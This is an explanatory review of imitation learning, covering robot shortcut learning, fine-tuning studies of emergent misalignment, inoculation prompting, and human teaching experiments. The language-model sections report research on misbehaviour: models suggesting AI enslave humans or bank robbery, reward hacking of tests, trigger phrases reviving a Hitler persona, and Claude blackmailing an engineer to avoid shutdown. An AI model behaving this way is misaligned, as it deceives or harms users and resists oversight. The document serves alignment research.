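| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% is much worse than guessing, so the model was reliably choosing the wrong object. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the instruction contained "red", even after the red object had moved to the top. It used the instruction but had learned "red" as the name of a movement. Task scrubbing would presumably not fix this, since it only makes a model depend more on the text. Being-H0.5 instead tended to take the upper object.

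The same paper includes a natural case of causal confusion. Robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, so in training, one burger left on the tray always meant that fries came next. When an episode began with only one burger on the tray, the models skipped it and went to the fries.

### From planted cues to natural ones

By planting a cue, researchers can show that a particular feature changed a robot's behaviour, because they altered little else. These experiments don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Researchers make the planted pairing perfect, while natural pairings usually have exceptions, and even a few exceptions give the learner some reason to use the right feature. The cup experiment suggests that the strength of the cue also matters a great deal. The same model's shortcut rate rose from 17.5% to 100% when a towel was added as a cue alongside the cup's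 colour.

Still, at least two of these results also appear when no one plants a cue. De Haan and colleagues wrote the previous action on the screen, and Wen and colleagues then found that policies recovered it from ordinary observations. An effect like that of the planted camera angle appears in models trained on data pooled from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues asked three such models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another laboratory's data. The researchers had to infer the cue afterward, and any of several visual features could have been responsible.

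The differences between models are relevant to the common hope that better pretraining will supply the prior that demonstrations lack. In the planted experiments, the demonstrations fit the cue and the instruction equally well, so the reason one model follows the cue and another avoids it must lie in the network's design, its initial weights or the training procedure. In that sense models bring a prior, and pretraining can improve it. SmolVLA's shortcut rate in the background test was 0% when its action part had already trained on other robot data and 100% when that part started from random weights.

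In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from first training the action part on images and movements without instructions. In a pick-and-place test, this raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. They suggest that an untrained action part tends to learn visual shortcuts before it learns to use the text, and damages the pretrained model's language abilities in the process.

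But π0 and π0.5 had also trained on large amounts of robot data, and they followed the planted cues almost every time. SmolVLA avoided the cue completely in both simulators but followed it in 27.5% of trials on the physical robot. Pretraining evidently gives a model a preference, but not necessarily the one the teacher would want, and an engineer can't tell which preference a model has from its scores on general benchmarks. The comparison is also narrow, since each model learned only two tasks at a time, and fine-tuning on so little variety may undo preferences that would survive a broader mixture. For now, an engineer who wants to choose a pretrained model by its preference would have to run crossed tests. The action margin makes these tests easier to run because it needs no robot trials, but someone still has to guess which cue to cross.

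## Language models trained on example answers

Companies also use demonstrations to turn language models into assistants. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer then trains it to imitate example answers, each paired with a prompt and written by a person or another model. This training makes each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual version of supervised fine-tuning as a form of behavioural cloning. The text so far corresponds to the robot's camera image, and the next token to its movement.

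### Content, style and speaker

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on replies by its best support agent, who gives correct answers in short sentences and ends each answer with a joke. These replies fit several possible intents. The company may want the model to copy the facts, the manner or both, or to resemble the agent in general, including on subjects the replies don't cover.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated prompts. Nothing in the examples indicated whether the Spanish was only for maths, or whether the teacher cared about the Spanish at all.

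Example answers are also evidence about who is speaking. In earlier work summarised in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and co-authors trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. The model then acted as if it lived in that century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. This is a reasonable reading of the examples, since a person who uses those bird names probably lives in the 19th century. But it is presumably not what someone compiling a list of old bird names would want.

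### Insecure code

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and co-authors called this *emergent misalignment*.

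Training on any narrow task can damage a model, so the result depends on the controls. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misbehaviour in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
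| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure set shows that training on code alone doesn't cause the effect. The educational set is more informative because its answers are identical to those in the insecure set, and only the requests differ. The requests change what the answers imply about the speaker. Somebody who supplies vulnerable code for a security class is following instructions, but slipping the same code to an unsuspecting user may be malicious.

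The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and co-authors chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and co-authors had fixed in advance. The rate rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and co-authors changed the prompts to resemble the coding tasks.

Later teams have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on the secure and insecure sets and had GPT-4o score their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

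| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In the two Qwen models, secure code also lowered the score, so the insecure content accounts for only part of the drop. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore measured the gap in scores between training on insecure code and training on secure code. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but of twelve openly available models, only two showed it in both training runs and three more showed it in one of the two. The two models that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. That threshold probably doesn't hold for other data, because smaller models have become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

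Training on bad advice seems to cause broad misalignment more strongly than training on bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but the correct sets did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than exaggerated ones.

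### Inferring the speaker

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation for why a model trained on faulty code or car advice would go on to suggest bank robbery. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting text requires modelling whoever wrote it. Fine-tuning then picks out and refines one character, the assistant. To predict what an example will teach, one should therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training makes the assistant more like that character.

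The Bayesian arithmetic from the green-ball room can illustrate this. Suppose the odds are initially 999 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that an honest assistant leaves an unannounced security hole in 1% of its programs while a malicious one does so in 50%. One insecure example reduces the odds of honesty to about 20 to 1. After two examples, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the assistant is malicious, and after three they are 125 to 1. But if the user asked for the hole, either kind of assistant would supply it, so the odds of honesty stay at 999 to 1 no matter how many examples there are.

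These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation. The calculation also leaves out an honest but careless programmer, who might write the same insecure code as a malicious one. You can't tell from the examples whether the programmer was careless or malicious, so the weight each explanation gets depends on the model's prior.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the idea that characters are involved. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, using a tool that breaks the activity down into millions of features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

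Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages the mechanism that keeps a model's characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morals while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less stable. A model could become both more villainous and worse at playing characters, so this adds to the persona account more than it refutes it.

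Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This result is harder to explain as the model inferring malice, because unpopular tastes aren't evil. But a model may associate them with characters who reject other conventions too.

### Inoculation prompting

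The educational control suggests that requesting insecure code stops the bad behaviour from spreading. Two papers from October 2025 propose a similar remedy for unwanted traits in training data, and both call it *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaves it out afterwards.

In the Spanish experiment, Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When new prompts omitted that sentence, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. For insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded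 one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that naming the trait makes it less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a planted cue like those in the robot experiments. They selected restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. They reversed this pairing in the test data. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way lost accuracy because it had learned to rely on ambiance. When they added an instruction to the training prompts to rate ambiance reviews higher, the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

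Such a prompt has to name the right cue. Instructions that named a different one, such as food, worked much worse, so the method helps little if the developer hasn't noticed the cue. The wording also matters. In another test, Wichers and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They found that the prompts that bring out a trait most strongly before training tend to be the best at containing it, so a developer can at least screen candidate prompts.

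A more serious limit is that the model may keep the trait and show it when a prompt resembles those used in training. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the educational training set and added phrases about preparing class materials to the test questions, to make them resemble the training prompts. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these questions, compared with nearly zero for the plain versions. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

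Prompts that bring a trait back can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues used data that had taught GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question contained a certain formatting instruction. They then trained new models on this data with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added. In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the claim when no such sentence was present, but repeating the sentence at test time brought the rate to almost 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the claim in some runs, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite.

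This resembles the ambiguity that inoculation was supposed to remove. The examples pair the trait with one sentence in the prompt, but they don't show which other sentences should count as equivalent. Diluting bad examples with good ones leaves a similar ambiguity. Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes, so that fish was the only cue for poison. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the prompt described someone bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

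Inoculation prompting may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it in this setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and co-authors that reported a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment. In Anthropic's setup, the model learns from its own outputs and writes out its reasoning, and both conditions seem to help. With the inoculation prompt present at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after imitating its own answers and 21.6% after imitating another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These fine-tuning tests only approximate parts of Anthropic's setup.

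### The goblins

Several of OpenAI's released models showed an odd habit in ordinary use, outside the context in which it was trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

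The habit began with a reinforcement learning score that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but tended to be higher for answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and answers with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Presumably nobody intended to reward the words themselves, which were an incidental feature of answers scored as playful.

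OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes how imitation could have spread the habit further. A model rewarded for playful answers mentions goblins more often, some of its answers go into the fine-tuning data, and a model trained on those data becomes more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

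This makes imitation a plausible contributor, but OpenAI gives no figure for its share. Measuring that share would require training a model without the creature examples and changing nothing else. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so the effects of the two causes can't be separated from the results of the fix either. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

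### What decides how far a trait spreads

Training small models to imitate answers that mention goblins is enough to make them mention goblins under prompts they weren't trained on. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that always mentioned goblins. They placed the same *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes the conversation, before every example in a training set. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the small model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under the same prompt and in 39% under other prompts. With some other training prompts, the habit spread much less.

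Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and more local characters that particular prompts bring out. If so, training under a prompt that brings out a character close to the default should change the model's behaviour under every prompt. To test this, they combined 15 system prompts with four behaviours: mentioning goblins, agreeing with users' wrong answers, reasoning more briefly, and *reward hacking* (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They fine-tuned two models on each combination, producing 120 versions.

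Before fine-tuning, the researchers fed each model 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and averaged its internal activity. The distance between this average and the average with no system prompt measured how far the prompt moved the model from its default character. After fine-tuning, they measured how narrow the trait was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. The further the training prompt had moved the model from its default, the narrower the trait tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

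A correlation could reflect some other property of the prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained a model to answer ordinary web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the gap between that prompt and others fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1.

They also tried the reverse, training the trait under "You are a helpful assistant" while penalising any change in how the model behaved without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, goblins appeared in 61% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under others. In a reinforcement learning test with a grader that the model could cheat, a similar penalty reduced reward hacking from 49.8% to 0.2% under the training prompt, while inoculation prompting reduced it only to 42.7%. The penalty keeps new behaviour out of the default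 character even when the developer wants it there, as when teaching an assistant to be honest.

Besides the prompt, the strength of the training affects how far a trait spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports. They varied the amount of data, the training time and other settings, and recorded how often each resulting model gave unsafe answers in the trained field and in others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself (DIY) projects. The two rates followed a regular curve, which becomes a straight line after a change of scale:

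Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ is the *probit*, which converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. When models were trained on medicine and tested on DIY, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across all models and settings (R² = 0.97). All 14 pairs of fields in the main comparison, including four for excessive flattery, had an R² of at least 0.9.

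With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, the formula predicts that a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the trained field will give them 16% of the time in the new one. If the rate in the trained field is 84%, the prediction is 31%, and if it is 98%, the prediction is 50%. The predicted rate therefore rises more when the trained-field rate goes from 84% to 98% (19 points) than when it goes from 50% to 84% (15 points).

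The regularity is weaker for models that were not used to fit the line, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. In one exception, for medical questions after training on extreme sports, the slope was 0.16 in one model and 0.39 to 0.66 in the others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also finds common patterns across models. After models were trained on one value, the pattern of changes in their other values had an average rank correlation of 0.76 between experiments.

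Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not detectably more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that version had already learned 93% of the skill, so they consider emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that shorter training mostly moves a model back along the same line, reducing the trait in both places.

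The curve may partly reconcile the two findings, because stopping training just before the end avoids the stretch where unsafe behaviour elsewhere grows fastest. A version of the model can also be misaligned even when no misalignment is detectable. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope by training only part of the network. For medicine and DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Restricting training had almost no effect on flattery, which increased in new fields at about the same rate as in the trained field.

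### Training on reasons

A developer can also add information to the answers themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Across three such tests, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Anthropic generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing and fine-tuned the model on them, but the rate fell only to 15%.

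The researchers then generated new answers to the dilemmas with an added instruction encouraging the assistant to consider its values, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant again made the right choice every time, but it explained why more often. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. An assistant might decline to blackmail someone because blackmail is wrong, because it might fail, or because the possibility didn't come up. The action alone is consistent with all three reasons, but a visible explanation rules out some of them.

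Three million tokens of a different kind of example achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. In the new examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself never had a chance to misbehave. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

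The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because better explanations came with better answers in general. The advice also went through a final rewrite that brought each answer closer to Anthropic's written principles. This was the most important step in preparing the advice, and leaving it out raised the rate to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward.

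The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes experiments in which researchers trained models on documents about values as well as on examples of behaviour. The documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value. It was not enough for the two to appear together in the data.

### Inferring a reward from example answers

Inverse reinforcement learning is another alternative to copying. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a version in which one part of the system learns a reward that separates expert answers from the model's own, while the model learns to produce answers that this reward doesn't separate from the expert's. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for the steps in an expert's written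 reasoning, because a model that only imitates those steps can go wrong once it departs from them.

Inverse reinforcement learning may differ only slightly from ordinary fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict answers therefore already contains an implicit reward for each token.

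That reward is as ambiguous as the rewards in the small world with two states and a goal. In Cao and colleagues' formula, with λ = 1 and no discounting, the reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability, plus an arbitrary number for the text before it, minus an arbitrary number for the text once the token is added. An inferred reward can help a model recover from its own mistakes, but we can't tell from it whether the expert cared about the Spanish or the capitals.

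### Pretraining as common sense

Many developers hope that pretraining will settle what example answers leave unclear. A model trained on text about millions of people should have learned that customers want facts more than jokes, and that few people who ask for code want security holes. Robot researchers rely on the same kind of knowledge when they ask a language model which features of a scene could matter.

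Three results are good evidence that language models have a strong prior, because without one the models could not have generalized so far from their training examples. The educational control worked because GPT-4o treated the same code differently depending on what the user had asked for. Training Claude on conversations about users' dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas of its own. Wang and colleagues found in their tests that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, even though such examples give little information about how to behave in most situations.

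The surprising results come from the same prior. In real text, people who use 19th-century bird names tend to share other traits, and so do people who hide flaws in programs. A model that picks up those traits is using its knowledge of people correctly, but the developer had a less typical reason for choosing the examples. Common sense should therefore help most when the developer's intent is the one the examples normally suggest. A security company that wants a model to write vulnerable code for testing but otherwise remain honest has to say so in the training data.

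The prior can also change during pretraining, so a developer can't measure it just once. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points during pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining continued. The researchers conjecture that the internal representations behind this kind of generalisation can suddenly break or recover. Examples that were harmless with one version of a model may therefore need testing again with the next.

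## How people demonstrate and how people interpret demonstrations

The conclusions a learner could draw in the green-ball room depended on how the teacher chose the balls. A teacher might pick at random, take whatever is in the nearest box, or consider what the learner will infer from each choice. People often do the last when they know someone is learning from them, and psychologists have measured how this changes their behaviour.

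### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing somebody else how to do it. In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved across a small grid to one of three goals, marked %, # and &. Everyone knew from the instructions where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them.

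People who reach a goal reveal where it is whichever route they take, but some routes reveal it sooner. Someone heading for &, for example, could go up and then right, or right and then up, but the first steps to the right would also suit someone heading for #. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the less ambiguous route in about 61% of rounds, compared with 35% for people who were doing.

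The second experiment is closer to robot teaching, because its goal carries over to new situations. People crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round, and white tiles earned 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. The 58 participants first practised with all eight. They learned from feedback which colours to avoid, then crossed a new grid without feedback. After that, the instructions stated which colours were safe. Half only had to collect points, worth two cents each. The other half also learned that somebody would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

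People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and moved back and forth between safe tiles of different colours.

| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles after the first one | 82% | 87% |
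| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The two groups earned about the same number of points from their own moves, since extra steps on safe tiles cost nothing.

### Choosing actions for what they reveal

Ho and colleagues explain these detours with a model of the teacher. The teacher works out how a person with each possible reward function would move if nobody were watching. From this, the teacher works out what an observer would infer from each path, using Bayes' rule and assuming that the person is just doing the task. The teacher then picks path j to convey the true reward R with a probability that depends on how strongly the path points to R:

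P(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α

The number α measures how selective the teacher is. At zero the teacher picks paths at random, and at very high values the teacher always picks the most revealing one.

This rule produces much better teaching in the green-ball room. The learner there gave "any ball" a probability of 8/9 after seeing a green, a red and a blue ball gripped, but only 2/63 after seeing three green ones. With α = 1, a teacher who means "any ball" would therefore choose one ball of each colour 28 times as often as three green balls.

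The teaching model fitted the showing group's moves better than ordinary planning did, even when the planner could behave more randomly. Ordinary planning fitted the doing group's moves better.

Showing also helps a learner that knows nothing about teaching. Suppose a person can step onto an orange tile or a white one, and the choices are otherwise equally good. A learner that assumes a slightly noisy person (λ = 1 in the earlier notation) expects orange half the time if it is safe and about 12% of the time if it costs 2 points. One step onto orange therefore multiplies the odds that orange is safe by 4.2, and three steps multiply them by about 74. One step onto white reduces the odds only by a factor of 1.8, so if an efficient person happens to cross only white tiles, the learner stays nearly as uncertain about the colours as before.

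Ho and colleagues confirmed this with maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the person is just doing the task. On average, it inferred rewards closer to the true ones when it learned from people showing how to do the task than when it learned from people just doing it.

Human observers also benefited from showing. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) played the recordings to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for recordings of showing as for recordings of doing. Telling observers that the person was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

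In another task, people had to show whether green "jumper" tiles were strong, carrying them two tiles forward three times out of four, or weak, doing so one time out of four. People now lost a point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Those who were showing still jumped more often than those who were doing, and they took more jumps that might land them on red. Even when such a jump fails, it can reveal that the person expected it to work. Showing multiplied observers' odds of a correct answer by 2.31, while telling observers about the teaching had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that there was little room for an effect because observers chose between only two possibilities.

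### Is it safer to take people literally?

A learner can interpret a demonstration *literally*, as somebody doing the task, or in a *teaching-aware* way, as somebody choosing actions to show the learner something. The teaching-aware interpretation gives the learner more information when the person really is teaching. But it also treats whatever the person left out as meaningful, even though the person may not have been thinking about the learner at all.

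Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking somewhere uses either surface equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts undecided and sees someone keep to the pavement, literal interpretation leaves a 1/3 probability that grass is allowed. Teaching-aware interpretation leaves none, since a teacher would have crossed the grass. If the person was teaching, the literal robot is only less certain than it could be. But if the person was just walking and grass is allowed, the teaching-aware robot becomes certain half the time that grass is forbidden.

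They prove that this asymmetry holds in every task where person and robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(teaching, aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, aware)

The left-hand inequality holds because the teaching-aware robot is by definition the best response to a person who is teaching. The middle one holds because a person who teaches is trying to help a literal learner, and the proof assumes that this at least doesn't make things worse. The last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who is just doing the task.

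The literal robot's two payoffs lie between those of the teaching-aware robot, so it has the better worst case. The theorem doesn't make it the better choice for a designer who is sure that people are teaching. But when Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the recordings from the coloured tiles, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were showing, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with people who were doing than the literal robot did with people who were showing.

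This is surprising, because other researchers had chosen the settings of the teaching-aware robot's model to match these same demonstrations. The robot also beat the literal robot when simulated people followed that model exactly. Part of the reason is that not everyone who is told to show does so. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of the showing group better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group. In a simulation with 70% teachers, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot was still ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

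A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed teaching and doing. It predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their proof, people with intent A give demonstration 1 twice and demonstration 2 once, while people with intent B give demonstration 2 twice and demonstration 3 four times. A learner that uses the correct frequencies for each intent, but assumes A and B are equally likely beforehand, can't choose between them after demonstration 2. A learner that also wrongly assumes B usually leads to demonstration 2 will favour B, which is right in two cases out of three. This second mistake helps only because it offsets the first, since B is actually twice as common as A. A designer who tests a model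 of people only by its predictions could miss this interaction.

Literal interpretation therefore seems the safer default when a designer doesn't know whether people are teaching. It loses little in these tasks, because most of the improvement came from what the teachers did rather than how observers interpreted it. However, much of this evidence comes from one set of recordings.

### Infants and the lamp

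Observers can also use the circumstances to judge which details a person chose. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes a 2002 test of this by Gergely, Bekkering and Király with 14-month-old infants. An adult bent over and switched on a light panel with her forehead. Beforehand, some infants saw her place her hands on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and wrap a cloth around her upper body, including her hands. The first group used their foreheads to switch on the light, and the second group used their hands.

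The researchers called this *rational imitation*. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so using the head may matter. If her hands are busy holding a cloth, she uses her head just because it is available. On this reading, the infants distinguished an intended feature from an incidental one after a single demonstration.

Some laboratories have replicated the basic result, but the explanation is in doubt. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. All of them also touched the lamp with their hands, so the copiers added the head touch to the ordinary method rather than replacing it. But when infants could get used to the occupied-hands scene beforehand, 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although the adult still had a good reason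 to use her head. This suggests that the unusual sight of the wrapped-up adult had distracted infants from what she did with her head. Copying fell to 8 of 15 when a distraction was added to the free-hands version, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) reports that infants could copy an unfamiliar action from memory but showed no evidence of rational inference. Paulus and co-authors proposed that infants copy an action when the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that other explanations fit those results as well.

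These accounts may all understate how much it matters whether the adult is addressing the child. *Communication in Action* reanalyses a 2013 study by Király and co-authors, in which the adult either called the infant's name and made eye contact first or didn't interact with the infant. Infants copied the adult's use of her head more when her hands were free than when they were occupied, but only if she had addressed them first. A learner who takes teaching into account would behave this way, because a teacher whose hands are free would be unlikely to use her head unless it mattered.

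Butler and Markman's 2012 experiment with older children made a cleaner comparison. While tidying up, an experimenter either appeared to drop a block on some paperclips ("Oops!"), placed it there deliberately without a word, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it there. The paperclips stuck to the block each time. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips after "Look, watch this" than in the other two conditions, which didn't differ detectably from each other. Since the children had seen the same physical result in all three conditions, their conclusions must have depended on what they thought the experimenter was trying to convey. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

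### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy steps they have good reason to think are irrelevant. In a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, three- and four-year-olds watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, using some actions that helped and some that visibly didn't. As *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts, the children copied both kinds, whereas chimpanzees dropped the useless actions when they could see how the box worked.

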